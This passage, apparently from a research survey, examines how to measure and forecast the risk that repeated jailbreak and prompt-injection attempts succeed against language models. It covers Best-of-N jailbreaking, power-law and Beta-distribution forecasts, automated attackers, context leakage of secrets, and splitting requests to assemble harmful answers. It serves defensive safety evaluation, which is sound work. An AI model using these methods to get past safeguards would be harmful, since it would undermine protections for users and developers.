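where h(ε) is the uncertainty, in bits, that goes with an error rate of ε. At 1% error, h is 0.08, so the attacker needs at least 0.92/I queries. Kaneko and Baldwin observe, correctly, that the uncertainty is less than log₂(1/ε), and conclude that N × I must be at least log₂(1/ε). But Fano's inequality subtracts the uncertainty. Replacing it with something larger leaves N × I ≥ 1 − 6.6, which rules out nothing.

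As a second test, suppose each query gives the attacker an independent hint that is right 52.5% of the time. Each hint carries 0.0018 bits of information. The table shows how many queries the attacker needs to reach a 1% error rate.

| | One query settles it | Hints right 52.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Kaneko and Baldwin's minimum | 6.6 | 3,683 |
| Minimum from Fano's inequality | 0.92 | 510 |
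| Enough, if the attacker fixes the number in advance | 1 | about 2,160 |
| Enough on average, if the attacker stops when sure | 1 | about 900 |

With hints, the attacker in the last row stops once the numbers of yeses and noes differ by 46. Both strategies beat the supposed minimum. The paper's companion proof, that attackers can reach the bound, contains a related error. Its appendix treats the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly evidence for the truth builds up, as mutual information. For weak hints, the divergence is about four times the mutual information, which is close to the ratio of 3,683 to 900.

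The 1/I scaling still holds for weak signals, so halving the bits per hint would roughly double every figure in the right-hand column. The formula is also nearly correct for an attacker who fixes the number of weak hints in advance and wants a very small error rate. For long hidden texts, it can be a valid lower bound on the number of queries. At 1% error, Fano's inequality gives a bound at least as high as the formula's once there are 211 or more equally likely possibilities.

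The slopes near −1 are therefore good evidence of the pattern but not of its constant factor, since changing that constant would leave the slope the same. Kaneko and Baldwin also report that no adaptive attack needed fewer queries than their minimum, but we would expect the same result if the attacks were far from the best possible.

The formula has a deeper problem with jailbreaks, where T is whether the attack succeeds. The attacker has to make the model comply, not just find out whether it will. Suppose a model complies with 10% of attempts, independently, and the attacker can see the result. Each attempt then has I = 0.47. A model that complies with 90% of attempts has the same I, because its behavior is equally predictable. For a 99% chance of success, the formula gives 14 queries for both models, but the attacker needs 44 against the first and 2 against the second.

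*Spore* uses the formula to estimate leakage, and concludes from how fast its error rate falls that GPT-5.4 leaks more than one bit per query. This doesn't follow, because a single query that leaks exactly one bit can reduce the error rate on a yes-or-no property to zero.

### What refusal training lacks

The mathematics for adding up leaks applies to language models as much as to databases. But it requires a figure for how much each answer leaks, which differential privacy can provide and refusal training can't.

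Data holders know a count's sensitivity, which is the most that one person's data can change it, and can set the noise to match. Nobody can put a similar limit on how much one answer from a language model could teach an attacker about a dangerous subject, because that depends on what the attacker already knows. The last missing detail may help the attacker more than all the earlier ones combined.

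Language models' answers are somewhat random, but developers usually set that randomness to get varied and fluent text, and it doesn't protect anything by itself. When Kaneko and Baldwin made models' output more random, the models leaked more and attacks needed fewer queries. Adding noise also works better for numbers than for explanations. A count that is off by ten people is still useful, but a medical explanation with random errors could hurt somebody.

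In differential privacy, a query's sensitivity and the added noise together give a proved limit on how much each answer leaks, whatever the question and whatever was asked before. A language model's refusal rate is measured only on the requests that were tested, and the next request may be quite different. Measured leakage has the same weakness. Accounting needs an upper bound on the leak, but attack experiments give only a lower bound, because a better attack might extract more.

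Image classifiers show that machine learning can sometimes provide a proof against attackers. In randomized smoothing, the system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if one label wins on a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, then no change to the image smaller than

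σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the image is safe from any change smaller than 1.16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is slightly more than moving a single value from one end of its range to the other, though an attacker could also spread the change thinly over the whole image.

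The proof covers every change within that radius at once, so an attacker gains nothing by trying ten million of them. Repetition matters only because the system has to estimate the winner from a sample of noisy copies, and each estimate has some small chance α of being wrong. Over N queries, the union bound limits the total risk to N × α. A moderately larger sample can offset this increase, because α falls exponentially as the sample grows. For example, keeping the total risk at 0.1% over a million queries takes roughly three times as many copies per query as keeping it at 0.1% for a single query.

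Jailbreaks are harder to certify against because they need not be small changes to a prompt. Two requests can mean the same thing and share hardly any words. Researchers have adapted smoothing to text by counting altered characters or words, but many rephrasings alter more of them than a certificate can practically cover. Such a certificate also guarantees only that the filter's decision stays the same under small changes. It doesn't prevent someone from assembling a harmful answer from permitted ones, since the filter may have judged every request correctly.

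### Secrets that a model holds for its user

Privacy accounting fits better when the secret is a specific piece of data, such as a user's password, health record or account number. AI assistants often have such data in their context, the text a model reads before it answers. A researcher can compare the model's outputs under two contexts that differ only in the secret, just as differential privacy compares the outputs from two databases that differ in one record.

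Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a random number and told them never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The team then trained small decoding models to guess the number from replies to ordinary requests. With the most revealing prompts, the decoders recovered every two-digit number in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit numbers, they got all the digits right 82% of the time with Opus, compared with 0.01% for random guessing. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast showed no measurable leakage for four-digit numbers.

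The leak also appeared in ordinary prose. A classifier predicted from routine replies whether a particular fact about the user had been in Opus's context, and its true-positive rate exceeded its false-positive rate by 32 percentage points. The gap was only 6 points for a judge model that just looked for the fact in the text, so tests that rely on such judges can miss most of the leak.

Fairoze and colleagues suspect that a model told to protect a number gives it away by avoiding it. Such small leaks can add up. Suppose a model names numbers from 00 to 99 at random but never names the secret one. Each answer leaks 0.0145 bits, and a filter would have no grounds to block any of them. The secret holds 6.64 bits, so an observer needs at least 458 answers on average to be certain of it. Waiting until all 99 other numbers have appeared takes about 513 answers on average. Counting bits works well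 here because the leak per answer is known exactly.

Telling a real model to be careful can backfire. The decoders got 5% of digits right when Opus had a terse instruction to keep the number secret, and 64% when the instruction was long and emphatic. Fairoze and colleagues argue that a defence would have to make a model's outputs almost equally likely whatever the secret is, which is close to the definition of differential privacy. They think developers could do this for a small, well-defined set of possible secrets, but it is unclear how to do it for arbitrary text.

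### What would settle the question

Privacy accounting would carry over to dangerous knowledge if someone found a defence that provably limits how much each answer leaks, for any question and after any history, and still gives honest users useful replies over thousands of queries. Randomized response has such a limit only if someone can supply the worst-case leakage, and it withholds most of the useful replies.

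An experiment could show whether a rougher kind of accounting is worth having in the meantime. Researchers could teach a model invented facts, so that they know exactly what an attacker believes beforehand, and measure how much the most revealing single answers leak. They could then let adaptive attackers ask 10, 100 and 1,000 questions and measure the total leakage. If the total stayed within the sum of the single-answer figures, a provider could use those figures as a working estimate, even without a proof. If it far exceeded the sum, most of the leakage would come from the dependence between answers. Tighter limits on single answers would then help little, and providers would have to judge a user's questions together to detect split-up requests.

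## The case for treating risk as a failure rate times attempts

Nobody can yet set an upper bound on how much one answer from a language model reveals, but anyone with access to a model can count how often attempts succeed. Researchers who treat risk as a failure rate times a number of attempts make perhaps a hundred attempts at each prohibited request, measure how the success rate rises with repeated attempts, and extrapolate to the thousands that a determined attacker might make.

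### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) started this line of work with the experiment in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used test set. For each request, a program sent the model randomly varied versions until it got a harmful answer or had made 10,000 attempts. Refusals did not affect how it varied later attempts. GPT-4o graded the answers, and people then checked every answer it flagged as harmful.

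Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one of 159 requests (0.6%) when each was asked once in plain wording. With up to 100 varied attempts at each request, it gave harmful answers to 41% of them, and with up to 10,000, to 78%. GPT-4o reached 89% at 10,000 attempts, and all eight models in the main test gave harmful answers to about half the requests or more. Getting harmful answers from GPT-4o to half the requests took 100 attempts at each and cost only $9.

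Developers have long since replaced these models, and the result that later work builds on is the shape of the curve. If every request had the same chance of success, Sonnet's 41% at 100 attempts would mean 0.53% per attempt, and the program would have broken 99.5% of the requests by 1,000. The real curve rose much more slowly. Hughes and colleagues found that it roughly follows a power law,

−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b),

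where a and b are constants fitted to each model. Sonnet's rates at 100 and 10,000 attempts imply a b of 0.28. If the same line continued, ten times as many attempts would raise the rate from 78% to 88%, and another tenfold increase would raise it to 93%.

The team also used the law to predict the success rate at 10,000 attempts from the first 1,000. For text, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for the models with the highest final rates, so a safety estimate based on them would understate the risk for those models.

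Grading affected the curve too. The program stopped at the first answer that GPT-4o flagged. If a person then overruled the flag, the request counted as unbroken, even though it had not had its full 10,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues say this is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 seem to level off.

The success rate per attempt also depends on how the attacker produces the attempts. For three models, 500 varied attempts succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as 500 repetitions of the plain wording. A wording that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time, so each success depended partly on chance in how the model sampled its answer.

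### Where the power law comes from

Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that a power law is surprising here, because the chance that any single request remains unbroken falls exponentially with repeated attempts. Averaged over all requests, that chance falls far more slowly.

This happens because p, the chance of success per attempt, varies between requests. A request remains unbroken after N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. In the simple but artificial case where p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of that probability is exactly 1/(N + 1), which is close to a power law with an exponent of 1.

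| Chance of remaining unbroken | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request with p = 50% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request with p = 5% | 59.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Request with p = 0.5% | 95.1% | 60.6% | 0.7% |
| Average over all p from 0 to 1 | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

As attempts accumulate, the chance that a single request remains unbroken stays high for a while and then drops quickly. The average across requests falls only about tenfold for each tenfold increase in attempts, because the requests still unbroken after N attempts are mostly those whose chance of breaking on each attempt, p, is below about 1/N, and another tenfold increase breaks only some of them.

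The success rates of real requests cluster closer to zero than in this example. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). The share of requests with rates below p is then proportional to p^b. If b is 0.28, about half of the requests with rates below one in a thousand also have rates below one in ten thousand. An attacker who makes ten times as many attempts therefore breaks only about half of the remaining requests.

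The theorem also explains why the attack's success rate against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every request within the permitted number of attempts, so no group of very resistant requests slowed the rise in the average.

The exponent therefore depends on the test set as much as on the model. Two teams could test the same model in the same way and get different exponents because one included more requests that the model almost never answers. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend first estimating the distribution of success rates, then calculating the exponent from it. On simulated data, this gave a relative error about ten times smaller than fitting a line to the averages.

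### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Feng and colleagues developed this idea into a forecasting method called SABER. It assumes that the success rates of the requests, now written θ, follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. The density is proportional to

θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1).

A small α means many requests have rates near zero, and a large β means few have rates near one. With α = β = 1, the rates are spread evenly, as in the table above.

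A request with rate θ has a (1 − θ)^N chance of remaining unbroken after N attempts. Averaging this over all requests is easy with a Beta distribution, because multiplying the density by (1 − θ)^N just adds N to the exponent of (1 − θ). The result is another Beta curve, with β + N in place of β, and comparing the areas under the two curves gives

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)],

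where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. As N grows, the second bracket approaches N^(−α). The first bracket doesn't depend on N, so it is a constant, C:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α).

For the values of α and β that jailbreaks usually produce, this approximation is accurate to about one percentage point from N = 20 onward. It nearly matches the earlier power law when success rates are high, because −log(ASR) and 1 − ASR are then almost equal. At lower rates the exponents differ, so they aren't comparable across papers. Sonnet's 2024 figures give an exponent of 0.28 for −log(ASR) and 0.21 for 1 − ASR.

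The last step removes C. Suppose a tester has measured the success rate at n attempts and wants to know it at N. Dividing the formula for N by the formula for n cancels the constant and leaves the anchored forecast:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Only α now has to come from a fitted curve. Halving the share of unbroken requests takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is four times as many if α is 0.5 and 16 times as many if it is 0.25. (One passage in the paper says that a small α makes risk grow quickly, but the paper's own formula implies the reverse.)

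To estimate α, Feng and colleagues count each request's successes in n attempts and fit the Beta distribution that makes those counts most likely. A simpler method uses each request's observed rate as its true rate, but this often wrongly treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as one that will never succeed. A request with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but less than a 1% chance of none in 1,000.

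The comparison tested SABER and the simpler method on the same 159 HarmBench requests, across all 12 combinations of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. With 100 attempts per request, SABER's forecasts for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method.

The average error makes both methods look somewhat better than they are, because in six of the combinations the true rate at 1,000 attempts was above 97%, which left little room for error. In the other six, SABER missed by 2.5 points on average and the simpler method by 17.3. SABER's worst forecast was 82.5%, when the true rate was 88.6%. Nine of its 12 forecasts were too low, the same bias Hughes's team found, so anyone who uses such a forecast as a safety limit should add a margin.

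The method is still fairly accurate with less data. With half as many requests, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and with 40 requests it was 2.9. The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. From 200 attempts per request, it predicted that three of the attacks would reach 95% success after 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

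All of this depends on the Beta distribution being a good fit, and nine of the 12 combinations passed a statistical test of fit. Researchers disagree about how far the law holds beyond the measured range. Each fitted α applies only to one set of requests, one attack and one judge.

The paper's most useful finding for testers may be that the attack that ranks first on a single attempt can fall behind over many. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random variation broke fewer requests on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, an attack that uses a specially trained model. Random variation overtook ADV-LLM at 15 attempts, and by 1,000 it had broken 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. Between 200 and 1,000 attempts, the share of unbroken requests fell from 16.7% to 7.4% under random variation, which implies an α of about 0.5. Under ADV-LLM it fell only from 33.1% to 24.8%, which implies an α of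 about 0.2.

### A worked example

The three prompt-injection rates that The Decoder published for Claude Opus 4.5 are enough for a rough forecast. They come from Agent Red Teaming (ART), an older Gray Swan benchmark. The share of unbroken cases fell from 66.4% at ten attempts to 37.0% at a hundred, a factor of 0.557. This gives an exponent α of 0.25, and each further tenfold increase in attempts should multiply the unbroken share by 0.557 again.

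| Attempts | Reported | If every attempt had a 4.7% chance | Anchored forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | (used for the fit) |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | (used for the fit) |
| 1,000 | | 100% | 79% |
| 10,000 | | 100% | 89% |

The law is only an approximation for large N, so it can't be extrapolated back to small N. For a single attempt, it gives a success rate of −19%. The exact Beta formula works at any N, but no Beta distribution fits all three figures. The one that matches the rates at 1 and 100 attempts gives 27.5% at 10, compared with the benchmark's 33.6%, and forecasts 84% at 1,000. The rate at 1,000 attempts would therefore probably be around 80%, with the choice of curve alone adding a few percentage points of uncertainty.

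The forecast for 1,000 attempts is also uncertain because it assumes the attacker can find many more attacks as good as those tested. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, those attacks came from a public competition among thousands of expert attackers. Gray Swan kept a subset that had worked on several models. Each attempt therefore used one of a limited stock of proven attacks, whereas random variations take no effort to produce.

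Other tests of Opus 4.5 used different kinds of attempts and found different rates. In a later competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and Gray Swan reported a success rate of 0.5% for Opus 4.5, the lowest of any model. Participants wrote new attacks as they went, and a successful attack had to cause harm and hide it from the user. In Anthropic's coding tests of the model with extended thinking, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10% of the time within 200 attempts.

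The power law also means that a filter can reduce an attacker's overall success by less than its block rate suggests. Suppose a filter blocks nine attacks in ten at random, so that every per-attempt success rate falls to a tenth. When those rates are small, 100 attempts with the filter achieve about as much as ten without it. In the Opus 4.5 example, the attacker's success rate within 100 attempts would fall from 63% to about 34%, rather than to the 6% that dividing by ten would give.

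### What developers report now

Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 no longer uses ART, because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Its replacement, Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, has more realistic scenarios and needs fewer attempts to distinguish between models. But the results now cover at most 15 attempts, down from 100, which leaves a much shorter curve to extrapolate from.

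Gray Swan enlarged the benchmark between July and September, from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The following rates come from Anthropic's July card and its September card for Claude Fable 5.1. The last column shows the rate that would result after repeated attempts if every case had the same single-attempt rate.

| Model and edition | 1 attempt | Within 15 | Within 15, at equal rates |
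|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July) | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 (September) | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 (September) | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

(The last figure for Fable 5.1 uses its unrounded rate of 0.07%.)

Within each edition, attackers' success rate within 15 attempts was lower for the newer Claude models, by nearly two-thirds for Opus 5 compared with Opus 4.8 and by about 85% for Fable 5.1 compared with Fable 5. The rate fell much less between OpenAI's models, from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, a single attempt against Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 attempts against Opus 5. By September, Claude's strongest rival was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were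 between 24% and 53%.

Sol fails within 15 attempts only about half as often as it would if every case had the same failure rate, so its failures must be concentrated in certain cases. An attacker who knew which cases could succeed on much more than 3.1% of attempts.

Almost all of these figures for rival models were published by a competitor. When VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents in 2026, it found results for repeated attempts only in Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had a single score against known attacks, and Google published no injection benchmark for Gemini 3.x. Gray Swan ran the tests itself and designed the benchmark with two government institutes and several developers, which is some protection against bias. The choice of models still matters because people in Gray Swan's competitions tailor their attacks to the models they are attacking,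 so those models do worse on the resulting benchmark. Anthropic dropped them from the September comparison for this reason.

Anthropic has since released two more models. According to its card, Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card. Fable 5.2 followed on November 9, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the model's card again has a section on prompt injection.

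A safeguard can look useful on a single attempt but give little protection over many. In tests of computer use, safeguards cut Shade's success rate against the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 14.2% to 9.1% on a single attempt. Within 200 attempts, the rate was 85.7% without the safeguards and 92.9% with them. Those percentages match 12 and 13 of 14 scenarios, the number in later versions of the test, so the increase is probably noise, but the safeguards clearly gave no lasting protection. They did somewhat better with Claude Opus 4.6, lowering the rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, according to VentureBeat.

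### What a fixed set of attacks can't show

A benchmark of known attacks measures how well a model resists attacks that people wrote before the model existed. A better score reflects a real improvement, but later attackers will have studied the new model. Anthropic has warned since the Opus 4.5 card that fixed sets of attacks can give "a false sense of security". It also reports tests in which Shade makes 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios.

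| Model and test | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Expected at equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, July | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 |
| Opus 5, July | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Opus 5, September | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 40 |
| Opus 5, September, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 40 |

(All with extended thinking and without extra filters against prompt injection.)

In the first three rows, the attacker broke far fewer scenarios than would be expected if every scenario had the same failure rate. The same unevenness across scenarios produces the power law. The rise for Opus 5 between July and September occurred because the later test included filters that divert some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which gave 57% of the answers.

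The last row covers a new version of Shade, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Extra filters against prompt injection cut its success rate from 90.93% to 18.21%, but it still broke all 40 scenarios across 200 attempts. Real attackers usually can't train on their exact targets as Shade did, and Anthropic adds that repeated attempts would make attackers easier to detect.

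Safeguards that stop every attack in a test may still fail under repeated attempts. In tests of browser use, Anthropic's strongest safeguards stopped all 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.27%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker would have a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. The attacks also came from earlier work against Claude Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't cover attacks designed for Fable 5.1 and its safeguards.

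No curve fitted to the old Shade's results could have predicted the new Shade's results. The formulas hold the attacker fixed as N grows, so they can predict the effect of more attempts but not of a better method. A developer who relies on them has to measure the curve again whenever a stronger attacker appears. Anthropic plans to use the new Shade as its main coding test.

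## Whether small tests predict what many attempts will do

A developer who tries each request 100 times and wants to forecast the results of 10,000 attempts has to assume something about the requests that never succeeded. Feng and colleagues assume that every tenfold increase in attempts cuts the share of unbroken requests by the same factor. Two other 2026 papers dispute this, and both propose alternatives in which a persistent attacker breaks more requests than a fixed factor would predict.

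The disagreement is about the exponent, which measures how steep the curve is at a given number of attempts. Making ten times as many attempts leaves about a third of the unbroken requests still unbroken if the exponent is 0.5, and a tenth if it is 1.

### Three assumptions about the hardest requests

The curve at a large number of attempts, N, depends on how common per-attempt success rates below about 1/N are, and a test of 100 attempts provides little direct evidence about rates that low.

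Under Feng's Beta distribution, each tenfold reduction in the rate towards zero keeps the same fraction of the remaining requests, so the exponent stays at α.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) assumes instead that success rates are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the fitted curve has a median rate of 1.2% per attempt. It puts 45% of requests below a rate of 1%, 7.7% below 0.1%, 0.31% below 0.01% and 0.003% below 0.001%. Each tenfold drop in the rate shrinks the share of requests by a larger factor, first about 6, then about 25, then more than 100. Extremely resistant requests are therefore much scarcer than a power law implies, and the exponent keeps rising.

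Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, allow for a floor below which no request's success rate falls. Their formula is

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN),

where e^(−μ) is the chance that the safest possible request gets a safe answer. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. Suppose instead that ν is 0.5 and even the safest request succeeds 1% of the time. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000, the power law divides the unbroken share by 3.2, and the exponential term divides it by a further 8,500 or so.

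| | Success rates close to zero | Exponent as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | thin out at a steady pace | constant |
| Biroli | thin out faster and faster | rises roughly with log N |
| Halder and colleagues, strong attack | stop at a floor | rises in proportion to N |

### The difference at 10,000 attempts

Biroli's fit for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives an exponent of 0.50 at 100 attempts and 1.51 at 10,000. The table compares the fitted curve with a forecast that matches it at 100 attempts and keeps the exponent at 0.5 beyond that.

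| Attempts | Exponent, log-normal | Unbroken, log-normal | Unbroken, exponent fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 7.2% | 11.6% |
| 10,000 | 1.51 | 0.43% | 3.7% |

Out of 1,000 requests, the fixed exponent predicts that 37 would survive 10,000 attempts, and the log-normal curve predicts four.

Biroli then made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests. The measured exponent did rise, from 0.49 at 100 attempts to 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000, but the fitted curve gives 1.21 at 3,000. For this model, the measured exponents imply that the unbroken share fell about tenfold between 100 and 3,000 attempts, which is more than the 5.5-fold fall the fixed exponent predicts and less than the 17-fold fall the fitted curve predicts.

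The log-normal curve did better when a stricter judge, the HarmBench classifier, graded the same answers. With this judge, the measured exponent rose from 0.24 to 0.65 over the same range, and the fitted exponent rose from 0.23 to 0.63. Biroli's forecasts of the unbroken share from the first 100 attempts were typically off by a factor of 1.07, compared with 1.7 for Feng's method. With the more lenient main judge, the factors were 1.2 and 1.9.

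A rising exponent would also explain why nine of Feng's 12 forecasts were too low. But the long runs covered only two small Qwen models and an attack that needs access to the model's weights. Biroli also tried the attack that Hughes's and Feng's teams used, but with only 100 variations per request, too few to show how the exponent changes with more attempts. The choice of curve also matters less when a model resists most requests. In a second set of 200 requests, 86 remained unbroken after all 1,950 attempts under the stricter judge, and every method's forecast of the unbroken share was within about 10% of the measured value.

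The three published prompt-injection rates for Claude Opus 4.5 show how much the choice of curve could matter for a commercial model. A curve with a fixed exponent, fitted to the rates at 10 and 100 attempts, forecast 79% at 1,000 attempts and 89% at 10,000. A log-normal curve through the same two rates forecasts about 87% and 97%. But it gives about 14% for a single attempt, compared with the reported 4.7%, so it doesn't fit these data well either. A cautious developer would plan for the higher forecasts, since the three rates don't rule them out.

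### Where an exponential could come from

Halder and colleagues found the exponential term when they used strong attacks on small Llama and OLMo models. Without an attack, the curves followed a power law. A stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, followed a power law even under attack. They explain the difference with a simplified model of text generation, in which a strong attack shifts so much probability towards unsafe answers that no request stays perfectly safe, while a weak attack leaves some requests almost unaffected.

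Biroli points to a more mundane cause, which is that every finite list of requests has a hardest one. Once the attacker has broken nearly everything else, the unbroken share depends on that request alone. If each attempt breaks it with probability p, the chance that it remains unbroken after N attempts is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the lenient judge, the unbroken share came to depend on the hardest of the 400 requests after only about 100 attempts. Among random subsets of the list, larger ones reached this point later.

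A longer list of requests would test this, because a real floor would not move as the list grew. The log-normal fit for the 7B model puts the hardest of 400 requests at roughly one success in 15,000 attempts and the hardest of 4,000 at nearly one in 50,000, so with the longer list the exponential fall should start after correspondingly more attempts.

Judging errors can also look like a floor. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, every request has an apparent success rate of at least 1%, which produces an exponential fall even if the model never fails. Biroli's main judge had this problem. Based on a blind human check of 500 answers, an estimated 14% of the answers it flagged were really harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier. On the 20 hardest requests, the check found real harm in two of 97 answers that only the main judge had flagged, so the far end of that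 curve mostly reflects the judge's errors.

A uniform error rate in the judge can't fully explain Halder's result, because the same judge should then have produced an exponential even without an attack. But the judge might make more mistakes on the odd answers that strong attacks tend to produce. Until someone checks this, the evidence for a real floor is weak, and the evidence for a rising exponent is moderately good but narrow.

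### Draws that are not separate attempts

All of these curves treat N draws as N separate attempts, which may be wrong without anyone noticing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Depth, Not Breadth* that they made this mistake in their own experiments. One of their attacks sent the same text every time to a model set to choose its most likely answer with a fixed random seed. The hundred answers differed only because of small quirks in how the computer batched its work, so the team had in effect made one attempt a hundred times. Nothing looked wrong because each answer was genuine. They turned up the model's randomness and reran the whole experiment.

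If a mistake makes all the draws for a request identical, the measured success rate at 100 attempts will equal the rate at one, and any forecast based on it will be far too low.

The usual calculation doesn't expose the problem. If k of M stored draws succeeded, the chance that a random N of them include a success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N),

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N draws from M. With five successes in 100 draws and N = 10, this is 42%. The result is correct for the stored draws however the tester obtained them, but it describes an attacker's chances only if the draws were separate attempts.

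As a check, Zhang and colleagues recommend counting the distinct answers to each request, dividing by the number of draws, and taking the median over all requests. Their repaired experiments scored between 0.97 and 1.00. A low score is only a warning, because a filter that blocks a request may return the same stock refusal every time.

Even distinct answers may not be enough, because a filter with fixed rules gives the same verdict whenever it sees the same text, so a hundred repeats test the model a hundred times but the filter only once. With the filter LlamaGuard in front of Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker broke 13 of 100 requests when the text stayed the same and 57 when the wording varied. Varying the wording made no clear difference to SAGE (67 requests broken with the same text and 74 with varied wording). In SAGE, the model judges a request and answers it in a single response, so every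 attempt produces a new verdict anyway. In a separate run, turning off the model's randomness cut the number of requests broken under SAGE from 59 to 16, but only from 96 to 83 for the undefended model.

Uneven success rates across requests can also eliminate one defence's advantage over another. On Gemma 2 9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and LlamaGuard stopped 95.6%. Over 100 attempts at each request, SAGE failed at least once on 12 requests and LlamaGuard on ten. If every request had the same success rate, they would have failed on 18 and 99, but LlamaGuard's failures were concentrated in a few requests.

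### From a list of requests to a whole deployment

The curves so far describe an attacker who keeps trying a fixed list of requests, so they depend on the requests with the lowest success rates. A company with millions of users has to worry instead about the few queries most likely to cause a failure. Jones and colleagues try to forecast how risky the worst of these will be.

Their basic measure is a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows some unwanted behavior. Even when a test produces no unwanted behavior, this measure shows the tester how likely each query was to produce it.

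Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. They then plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives a reason to expect a straight line at the top end. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution, and for one of these, the Gumbel, the upper tail is a straight line on such a plot. The Gumbel-tail method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to the size of the deployment.

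For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. Between these two points, −log p shrinks by a third. On a straight line it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase in queries:

| Queries | Forecast for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
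| 100,000 | 1.7% |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failure at all.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which they could calculate without sampling. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, starting from as few as 100 queries, 72% of forecasts were that close.

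The average error over all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The successful 72% of forecasts were off by at most a factor of ten, so the others must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was under two percentage points.

For safety, underestimating risk is worse than overestimating it. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. (Jones and colleagues call the simpler method log-normal, but it makes a different assumption from Biroli's.) Ordinary queries provide little information about extreme ones, which is probably why the simpler method did worse.

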